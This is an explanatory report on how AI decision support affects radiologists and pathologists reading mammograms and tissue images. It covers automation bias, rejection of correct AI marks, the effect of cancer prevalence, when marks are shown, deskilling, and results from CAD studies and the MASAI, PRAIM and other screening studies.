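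The Nottingham readers were also very experienced. They handled false marks well, but lost nearly half their sensitivity when the AI missed a cancer. One plausible reason is that an expert can examine and reject a falsely marked spot, but has to search the whole image as carefully as if working without the software to find a cancer it missed.

Wrong AI advice also affects pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. Their estimates improved on average with AI, but they abandoned a correct judgement for incorrect AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied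 on it more, so readers cannot reliably judge from their own confidence whether they are relying on it too much.

### Older computer prompts

Long before the current systems, clinics used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Its effect on readers sometimes differed from the one seen in Nottingham. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. The software marked the right place in 16 of the 31. With its marks, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

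These readers became more willing to recall women, while the Nottingham readers became less willing. The older software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82% of the mammograms without cancer, so readers had few chances to be reassured by an unmarked one. Current software is much more selective, which saves time but makes an unmarked mammogram more reassuring.

According to *The message matters*, people in laboratory experiments miss more cancers when CAD software fails to mark the tumour, or marks somewhere else, than when they have no software at all. Psychologists did most of this research, and they trained students to search mammograms because students have time to read thousands of images.

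### When readers move towards the AI's answer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested the whole procedure of double reading and consensus in a Swedish experiment. It used screening mammograms from 758 women at Karolinska University Hospital, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software. The software flagged examinations at a threshold of 40 out of 100, which matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

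| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists alone | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI, the radiologists' results fell between their own earlier results and the software's. They found 16 cancers they had missed earlier but missed 39 they had found earlier, a net loss of 23. They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women. This trade-off would look worse in ordinary screening, where the original radiologists already had a specificity of 98% and so had few false alarms to prevent.

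Readers withdrew a suspicion 168 times after seeing the AI's output and added one only six times, counting the two reading positions separately. In 57 of the 168 withdrawals, the woman had cancer. The number of invasive cancers the radiologists found fell more among tumours up to 15 mm (from 134 to 119) than among larger ones (from 134 to 128).

Readers gave up about 23% of their suspicions about architectural distortion and 8% of those about calcifications. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that wrong AI advice was more likely to sway readers when the signs were subtle. That may be too simple, because readers were usually right to give up on a distortion (36 of the 46 women were healthy) and usually wrong to give up on calcifications (12 of the 17 had cancer). Some of the changes in both groups would have happened without any AI, since radiologists don't always agree with their own earlier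 readings.

### When support raises accuracy

AI support can also improve readers' overall performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 screening radiologists on 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. The study, from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, also used eye tracking.

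| Measure | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the tumour | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Share of the breast looked at closely | 11.1% | 9.5% |

AUC clearly improved, but the rise in sensitivity fell just short of statistical significance, and chance could explain the changes in specificity and reading time. The radiologists spent longer on the tumours and looked closely at less of the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. That is true when the software marks the cancer, but a cancer it misses lies in the part of the breast that readers now examine less.

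Gommers told RSNA, in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them read clearly normal cases faster, while high scores prompted a second look. She thinks the risk from wrong advice is fairly low because AI performs about as well as radiologists. That is reasonable for an average cancer, but less reassuring for a type on which the AI does much worse than its average.

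The Radboud and Nottingham results are compatible. The software missed 35% of the cancers in the Nottingham set because the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. The Radboud set was not built around the software's mistakes, so it probably contained far fewer of them. If so, even if readers did much worse on those cases, the overall result would have changed little.

### The break-even sum

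Whether AI advice finds more cancers overall depends on how often the AI misses one, how much readers lose when it does, and how much they gain on the rest. Write m for the share of cancers the AI misses, L for the percentage points of sensitivity that readers lose on those, and g for the points they gain on the others. The two effects cancel out when

(1 − m) × g = m × L, so g = mL / (1 − m)

Take the 14% miss rate from the Korean study of invasive cancers and the 32-point loss from Nottingham:

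g = 0.14 × 32 / 0.86 = 5.2 points

In the Korean study, the AI found 943 cancers and missed 154. If readers' detection rate on those 154 fell by 32 points, they would miss about 49 more cancers. To make up for that, they would have to find 49 more of the 943 that the AI found, or 5.2%. That is possible if they would miss at least that many of the 943 without the AI. The Radboud radiologists gained 5.5 points across all cancers, which includes any losses on cancers the AI missed.

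The sum looks much worse for cancers that the AI often misses. The table keeps the 32-point loss and changes only the miss rate.

| Cancers | AI's miss rate | Gain needed on the cancers the AI finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancers in the Korean study | 14% | 5.2 points |
| All cancers in the Emory study | 27% | 11.8 points |
| Non-invasive cancers in the Emory study | 45% | 26.2 points |
| An imaginary rare type, of which the AI finds 40% | 60% | 48 points |

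In the last row, a reader who already finds more than 52% of the cancers that the AI detects cannot break even. A programme could therefore find more cancers in total after introducing AI advice but fewer of a rare type, and its overall results would not show the drop.

These numbers are only an illustration, because the 32 points come from one small experiment with difficult cases, and the miss rates come from different versions of the software and different patients. The loss also can't be larger than the reader's unaided sensitivity. If readers working alone would find only 10% of very faint cancers, wrong advice can lower their sensitivity to those cancers by at most 10 points. The largest possible losses are on cancers that a reader would easily have seen alone, including unfamiliar but conspicuous ones.

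### When readers reject correct advice

People sometimes distrust software too much, which five radiology societies call algorithmic aversion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. A French experiment found signs of both problems. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists at Strasbourg the annotations of a first reader, either a colleague or an AI system. The radiologists knew which it was for half the cases.

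When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI rather than a human. Most of these corrections involved false alarms. The radiologists did less well with missed cancers. When the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in 20 of 52 readings.

The radiologists also dismissed 13 correct AI marks, mostly on small masses and subtle asymmetries, but no correct marks from a human colleague. In six of the 13 cases they did not know that the marks came from AI, so distrust of software can't be the whole explanation. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that badly fitting boxes around the tumours or the large number of false alarms may have contributed. The AI's specificity was lower than the human first readers', so a radiologist might reasonably have given its marks less weight even without knowing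 their source.

So a woman can still get a normal result after an AI has found her cancer. Every mark that readers wrongly reject lowers g in the break-even sum.

### Why rare cancers are easy to overlook

Readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare, whether or not they use AI. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms its 14 radiologists read during that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases. Six of them later read all 100 test cases in a single session, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12% of the same cancers.

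Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the later laboratory session, so those seven tumours were visible. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed they were reading for real patients.

Simpler search tasks give similar results. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is probably because people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and because they want more evidence before saying a target is there.

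The Karolinska figures fit this explanation. Half the women in the set that the study radiologists read had cancer. Even without AI, these radiologists found far more of the cancers than the original radiologists had in ordinary screening, but they also raised many more false alarms.

This affects how to read the experiments on automation bias, because all the mammography studies above used sets with a far higher proportion of cancers than screening. Their readers were probably more alert than they would be at work, so the unaided sensitivity of 71% in Nottingham may be higher than readers would achieve on the same cancers in a clinic. Wrong advice could do less harm in a clinic than in the experiments, because a less alert reader has less sensitivity to lose. It could also do more, since Kunar describes research in which wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare.

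Software that sorts examinations by risk changes how often each reader sees cancer. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculates that removing the least suspicious half of examinations would raise the share with cancer among the rest only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. He wants to know whether readers would behave as if the share were much higher.

The examinations that the AI tags as normal may be a bigger problem. In the German screening study, the software could show these one after another for fast reading, and Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists read them this way. Radiologists found a cancer in only about one in 5,800 of these examinations. Someone who reads thousands of mammograms tagged "normal" in a row without finding a cancer will find it especially hard to notice the one that shows one.

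### Reading before seeing the AI's output

The most common advice is to look at the mammogram before the AI's marks. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer". Anchoring means sticking too closely to the first opinion one sees. US clearance for Lunit's software already requires this order, and readers in the Swedish MASAI trial also followed it, according to Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

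Kunar had 20 students each read 1,000 mammograms with the software's marks visible from the start and 1,000 with the marks shown only after the student had given a first answer. Kunar had pasted a tumour into one image in ten. The software marked 60 of every 100 tumours correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and marked nothing for the other 20.

Students who answered before seeing the software's marks missed 21% of the tumours, compared with 29% when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. The benefit came mainly from images where the software marked the wrong place. When it marked nothing, as usually happens when AI misses a cancer, answering first made no reliable difference. Students who answered first also ignored more of the correct marks, missing 11% of correctly marked tumours instead of 6%. They may have been reluctant to change an answer they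 had already given.

Kunar recommends that, by default, readers in all clinics examine each image before seeing the AI's marks. The evidence for this is weaker than the recommendation suggests, because the students tested had no medical training and all the tumours came from four patients. The students also spent only about half a second on each image after the marks appeared, which no radiologist would do.

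Others see advantages in showing the AI's output from the start. Gommers describes the marks as visual cues that guide attention, which they can do only if they appear while the radiologist is still searching. For chest CT scans, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that several studies also found shorter reading times, with only slightly poorer performance, when radiologists saw the marks while reading rather than afterwards.

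Leaving the AI until last may also make the reader's first search less thorough. Kunar cites research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that marks would follow looked at less of the image in their first search than people who had no software. They seem to have relied on the marks to catch what they missed. If radiologists do the same, the AI may influence even a first reading made without it. Kunar's students still missed fewer tumours overall when they searched the image before seeing the marks, so for them the benefit outweighed any such effect.

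The disagreement over when to show the AI's marks depends partly on which error matters more. A programme has a reason to show them early if its main concern is readers overlooking cancers the AI can detect, and late if its main concern is cancers the AI cannot recognise. The evidence that showing marks late helps readers find cancers the AI has not marked is weak. Gommers told AuntMinnie, in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that finding the most effective moment is essential for safe use. Her team is comparing marks that appear immediately with marks that appear on request.

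In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose whether to see the marks and did so for only 34% of images. They raised fewer false alarms than when the marks always appeared (17% compared with 30%) but missed more tumours (32% compared with 26%).

### Showing how reliable the AI is

AI software could help keep readers from trusting it too much by warning them when it is likely to be wrong. Manisha Bahl and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital tested this and presented the results in late 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, explains that their software sorts cases into three zones. Positive AI results are reliable in one zone, and negative results are reliable in another. In the third, uncertain zone, the software suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

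Mean sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly. This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but it comes from a conference presentation, and Bahl says larger studies with more readers are needed. Overall AUC did not differ significantly either, which is hard to reconcile with such a large rise in sensitivity. About a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, so the test set was also very unlike screening.

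The method would not help with a novel cancer that the software confidently scored low. It would class the cancer as a reliable negative, which would give the reader even more reason to move on to the next case.

There is less evidence for explanations. Conti recommends AI that shows how it reached its conclusion, and Dratsch has suggested teaching users about the software's reasoning. The most common explanation is a heatmap. Pesapane warns that it shows where the software found something suspicious but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The interface in Dratsch's experiment had a heatmap, and radiologists still followed the wrong advice. The experiment didn't compare results with and without it, so it is unclear whether the heatmap helped or did harm. When the software misses a cancer, a heatmap explains little because the software has nothing to highlight.

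### Changing the number of marks

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set thresholds to reduce missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that the number of marks should not increase, because reading times were longer when there were more marks. For a given system, these two aims conflict, because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds false marks. The Nottingham experiment used one threshold throughout, so it did not test the recommendation, which is an inference from its results.

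In the older CAD experiment, most normal mammograms had marks on them, roughly as they would with a very low threshold. Readers found more cancers but also recalled many more healthy women. Readers who see frequent false marks can also learn to ignore the correct ones, as may have happened in Strasbourg.

### Training and accountability

Some experimental evidence supports telling people how the software fails. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that people who knew about the drawbacks of CAD in advance depended on it less and still benefited from its correct marks. In Strasbourg, all the radiologists received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. They corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

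Neither result shows how long the effect lasts. A warning that works during a two-hour experiment may have less effect after months in which the software is nearly always right. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna says that experienced radiologists who are used to the software performing well may overlook a change after an update.

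Accountability is the most popular remedy, but these studies did not test it. Dratsch and Gommers both say radiologists should feel responsible for their own decisions. Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna has proposed comparing each radiologist's results with a benchmark and giving continuous feedback. Radiologists would get feedback on false alarms long before feedback on missed cancers, so those under pressure to perform well might learn to recall fewer women.

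### Loss of skill

Over time, readers who depend on AI could become worse at reading without it. The mammography experiments above don't measure this, because they compare readers with and without AI over only a few weeks. A test of lost skill would have to measure unaided reading before and after months or years of routine AI use. It would also need a comparison group without AI, since readers' performance can change for other reasons.

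The risk is probably different for trainees, who may never acquire skills that an experienced radiologist might lose. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for changing an assessment after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI having pointed out something they had overlooked and their trusting the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

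Trainees may learn to recognise the next tumour by looking again at one that was overlooked, but they learn nothing new about an image when the software's agreement merely makes them more confident. In Dratsch's study, the least experienced radiologists were the least confident in their own ratings and the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Clauser recommends taking particular care in preparing trainees and young radiologists, and researching how automation bias affects learning.

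Rare cancers make the problem worse. At a rate of six cancers per 1,000 women, a trainee who reads 5,000 screening mammograms will see about 30 cancers, and may see none of a type that makes up 1% of cancers. Radiologists learn many of the uncommon types from teaching collections and colleagues, and they need that knowledge most when the software marks nothing.

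## What happened when AI advised readers in real screening

The United States adopted computer advice on mammograms years before large studies tested it, and those studies found little or no benefit. Current AI has done much better. In the biggest randomised trial so far, Swedish readers with AI support found 29% more cancers than pairs of readers without it. That result is hard to reconcile with experiments in which wrong advice made experienced readers miss cancers.

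### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, after promising results on test sets. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 clinics used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

CAD software looked for features that its programmers had specified in advance, such as clusters of bright specks. It put up to four marks on an average screening examination, and the radiologist checked whether any needed a second look. Because cancer is uncommon in screening, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 marks on harmless tissue for every mark that led them to a cancer.

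The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in everyday use came out in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states, and seven of the clinics introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the biopsy rate rose by about 20% and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, a drop too large to put down to chance. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that. Only 156 women at the seven clinics had cancer after CAD arrived, so the study could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before CAD and 4.20 after). Across all 43 clinics, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

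A larger study published in 2015 also had disappointing results, even though radiologists might by then have had better software or more practice with it. The ASCO Post reports that Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. The 271 radiologists were neither more sensitive nor more specific with the software. They found more non-invasive cancers (DCIS) with it, but no more invasive ones, probably because CAD was good at marking calcifications, the usual sign of DCIS.

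A randomised British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, was more favourable, concluding that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. Its findings may differ from the American ones partly because its readers followed a trial protocol, while American clinics used the software as they saw fit.

In the CAD experiment with 19 radiologists, the software raised both sensitivity and recalls. In American clinics, recalls clearly rose, but sensitivity did not clearly improve. Pesapane blames the way clinics evaluated CAD and read alongside it as much as the technology. Either way, the gain on the test set poorly predicted what happened in screening.

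### How the MASAI trial worked

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The trial excluded nobody who was eligible for screening, and only 172 women declined. Most participants were aged 40–74 and were invited for screening every 18 to 24 months.

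Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Transpara 1.7.0 scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to give each score to roughly a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher.

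Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they could see the marks only after switching them on at the end of their own reading. They were instructed to recall any woman whose score was in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A person therefore looked at every mammogram, but only 3,800 examinations in the AI group, or 7.2%, scored high enough for two readers. Hernström and colleagues showed readers the score early to create "a beneficial bias", in which readers would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations and look harder at high-scoring ones. The risk is that a cancer with a low score gets one reader instead of two, and that reader has already seen a score suggesting that cancer is unlikely.

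The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results.

### More cancers from fewer readings

The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was not reported until 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues). Jessie Gommers, the first author, also led the Radboud eye-tracking experiment. The table combines this paper's results with the earlier ones. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly which true values fit the data.

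| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 29% more (9% to 51% more) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1.9% (1.8–2.1) | 8% more (1% fewer to 17% more) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1% more (9% fewer to 11% more) |
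| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% (27.8–33.3) | 25.5% (22.9–28.3) | 19% higher (4% to 37% higher) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | 6.7 points higher |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | None |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

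The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so it had only seven more false alarms. CAD had never come close to finding so many more cancers with so few extra false alarms.

Radiologists were told to recall nearly every woman whose score from the software was in the top 1%, but they recalled 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues see this as proof that radiologists need the final say, because recalling every woman with a high score would have caused many more false alarms.

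The gain in the full trial was larger than in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the interim rates as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. The two estimates are close enough that chance would also explain the change.

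### Why interval cancers matter most

The number of cancers found at screening leaves out any that both the AI and the reader missed. Interval cancers are the earliest evidence of such misses.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure, because some were invisible or absent at the last screening and no reader could have found them. In England, reviewers looking back can see the cancer on only about 20% of the earlier mammograms. If the Swedish cases were similar, perfect reading would have prevented only about 19 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group. But random assignment should divide the undetectable tumours about equally between the groups, so any difference too large to be due to chance would come from how radiologists read the mammograms.

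MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the rate of interval cancers was more than 20% higher with AI than without it. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed.

The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* uses the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts but stronger than the statistics support. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. For 53,000 women, that is between 37 fewer interval cancers and 15 more. Ruling out a large increase is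 still valuable because radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without.

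Random assignment should also have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet the AI group's total was 65 higher. Some of that difference could be chance. Double reading would probably have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening, and finding those sooner may help the women. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused symptoms and the woman has treatment she did not need.

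Hernström and colleagues point out that AI did not increase detection of low-grade DCIS, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. Each group had three such cases. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### What MASAI shows about types of tumour

The most reassuring results are for aggressive cancers. Luminal A has the best outlook of the molecular types, so doctors worry more about the others. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives some of the interval figures in this table.

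| Invasive cancers | Found at screening, AI | Found at screening, double reading | Interval, AI | Interval, double reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 270 | 217 | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than 2 cm | 44 | 48 | 38 | 48 |
| All types except luminal A | 98 | 77 | 43 | 59 |
| Luminal B | 65 | 58 | 23 | 30 |
| Triple-negative | 16 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| HER2-positive with hormone receptors | 13 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

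With AI, screening found 16 of 28 triple-negative cancers, compared with 6 of 22 without it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI support did not make readers overlook these tumours. Sensitivity was also higher with AI in women with extremely dense breasts (71.1% compared with 60.0%).

Pathologists also classify tumours by how they look under a microscope, and this classification is closer to the question of rare presentations.

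| Microscopic type | Found with AI | Found with double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special type (ordinary invasive cancer) | 204 | 155 | 1.31 (1.06–1.62) |
| Lobular | 31 | 40 | 0.77 (0.48–1.23) |
| Tubular | 10 | 5 | 1.99 (0.68–5.83) |
| Mucinous | 8 | 4 | Too few |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 1.20 (0.37–3.92) |
| Other invasive types | 11 | 8 | 1.37 (0.55–3.41) |

Lobular cancer is the only type that AI-supported screening found less often. Chance could easily explain the difference, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that showed no sign of lobular cancers getting lower scores. But one would expect MASAI's rules to reduce detection of faint cancers, because a lobular tumour that scores 9 is read by one radiologist instead of two. Comparing the number of lobular interval cancers in the two groups would help show whether the difference is real.

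For the rarer types, the AI group did as well or better, but the estimates are very uncertain. For tubular cancers, the AI group's true rate could be anywhere from a third lower than the other group's to nearly six times higher.

In a trial of this size, the totals could not reveal a failure on a rare type of cancer. A type that makes up 1% of cancers would account for about four of the 355 cancers in the double-reading group. If readers without AI found three of four such cancers and readers with AI found none, the AI group would have at most three more interval cancers, while the trial's estimate of the overall difference in interval cancers is uncertain by about 50. A trial would need nearly 900,000 women per group just to include 60 cancers of that type in each group.

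Slow-growing cancers that readers miss are a further problem because they may never count as interval cancers. A tubular or mucinous cancer, for example, may cause no symptoms for two years, and the next screening may then find it.

### Germany's PRAIM study

In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, two people read every examination regardless of the software's result. The software gave advice through a "normal" tag in the worklist and a safety-net alert.

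The AI group included 260,739 women, and 3,959 of their examinations scored high enough for an alert, which appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, though the second reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knew how many of the rejected alerts were for women who had cancer.

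After statistical correction, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 2.5% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference.

The correction matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, for practical reasons such as the AI viewer's lack of a zoom function at first. The comparison group therefore received a disproportionate share of the suspicious examinations and cancers, which made the AI group's detection rate look too low.

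To correct for this, the team estimated each examination's chance of ending up in the AI group (its propensity score), given who read it and whether the software had tagged it "normal". The analysis gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to end up in one group as the other. Without the correction, the AI group's detection rate was only about 8% higher (6.4 compared with 6.0 per 1,000), so more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction.

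The team also tested the method on a fictitious intervention that should have had no effect, and they found almost none. But the method can only correct for causes that the team knew about and recorded. If radiologists also tended to use the AI viewer on quieter days, for example, some of the gain could come from having more time.

Much of the increase was in DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. Detection of grade 3 invasive cancers, the fastest-growing grade, was 28.7% lower with AI (48.4% to 1.4% lower). A study with this many comparisons will produce some odd results by chance, and the AI group in MASAI had slightly more grade 3 cancers. The lower detection in PRAIM is still the study's result that most needs follow-up, because aggressive tumours that readers miss tend to appear as interval cancers, and the 2025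 results did not include interval cancer data.

### General radiologists in the United States

Most American mammograms have only one reader, who is a general radiologist in about 70% of cases. A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 tested whether AI could bring general radiologists up to the level of breast imaging specialists. McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) had presented the results in *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*. They compared 577,742 mammograms from before and after five radiology practices introduced software from DeepHealth, McCabe's employer.

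| Radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000, before | Cancers found per 1,000, after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 general radiologists | 3.76 | 4.99 |
| 35 breast imaging specialists | 4.47 | 4.76 |

The improvement was statistically significant for general radiologists but not for specialists. General radiologists also recalled more women (10.4%, up from 9.06%), or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. That is far more than in MASAI, though the share of recalled women who had cancer also rose.

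Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that the general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the specialists 11. Long experience evidently doesn't replace specialist training, and readers with more room to improve may gain more from AI.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI's advice. The software marked suspicious spots while the radiologist was reading, but there was also a second step, called Safeguard Review. If the AI rated an examination as suspicious and the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast imaging expert also reviewed it. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), the company's own account, credits the combination. A general radiologist's results would probably improve if an expert checked some of their cases,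 regardless of what the software marked.

The radiologists knew about the extra review, which may have affected whom they recalled. Other changes between the two periods could also have affected the results, and there were no data on interval cancers. In the "before" period, radiologists were already using older CAD software, so the comparison is between two generations of computer advice.

### Separating the advice from the triage

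MASAI changed two things at once. Its triage removed the second reader from about 93% of examinations, and its advice (the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall) gave the remaining readers more information. The triage accounts for the 44% drop in readings, but removing a reader does not in itself find cancers, so the extra cancers found must be due mainly to the advice. The number of readers cannot explain the gain, because any examination that two people read in the AI group would also have had two readers in the comparison group.

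The separation is not perfect, because the score both determines how many people read an examination and indicates how suspicious they should be. Grouping the high-risk examinations together also means readers see cancer more often, which could make them more alert even without any marks.

A Spanish study comes closer to testing advice alone. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) followed 11,998 women in Córdoba. Two radiologists read every examination with Transpara's marks in view, and the clinic recalled a woman if either radiologist wanted to. The radiologists found 9.0 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.8 in a matched group from the year before, and the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%.

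An increase that large probably isn't all due to AI. The comparison year began in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. If some women put off screening that year, their cancers would have added to the following year's total. The Córdoba study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI (five compared with nine), as MASAI did, though again the numbers are tiny.

| Study | Readers per examination with AI | When readers saw the AI's output | Comparison group | Cancers found | Recalls |
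|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Hernström and colleagues) | One, or two for the highest scores | Score first, marks at the end | Randomised | 29% more | 8% more |
| PRAIM (Eisemann and colleagues) | Two | "Normal" tag first, alert at the end | Readers' choice, then correction | 17.6% more | 2.5% fewer |
| Córdoba (Elías-Cabot and colleagues) | Two | While reading | Previous year | 54% more | 13% more |
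| US general radiologists (McCabe and colleagues) | One, plus an expert for some | While reading | Earlier months | 33% more | 15% more |

A Hungarian programme used AI only as an extra check after both readers had finished. It found 5–13% more cancers with little effect on recalls, according to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*. In Britain, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* reports a 10.4% increase in cancers found, without more recalls. AI advice seems to help readers find more cancers in several countries and arrangements, though the size of the gain varies a lot. By contrast, AITIC, a later Spanish study covered in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, left low-risk examinations unread.

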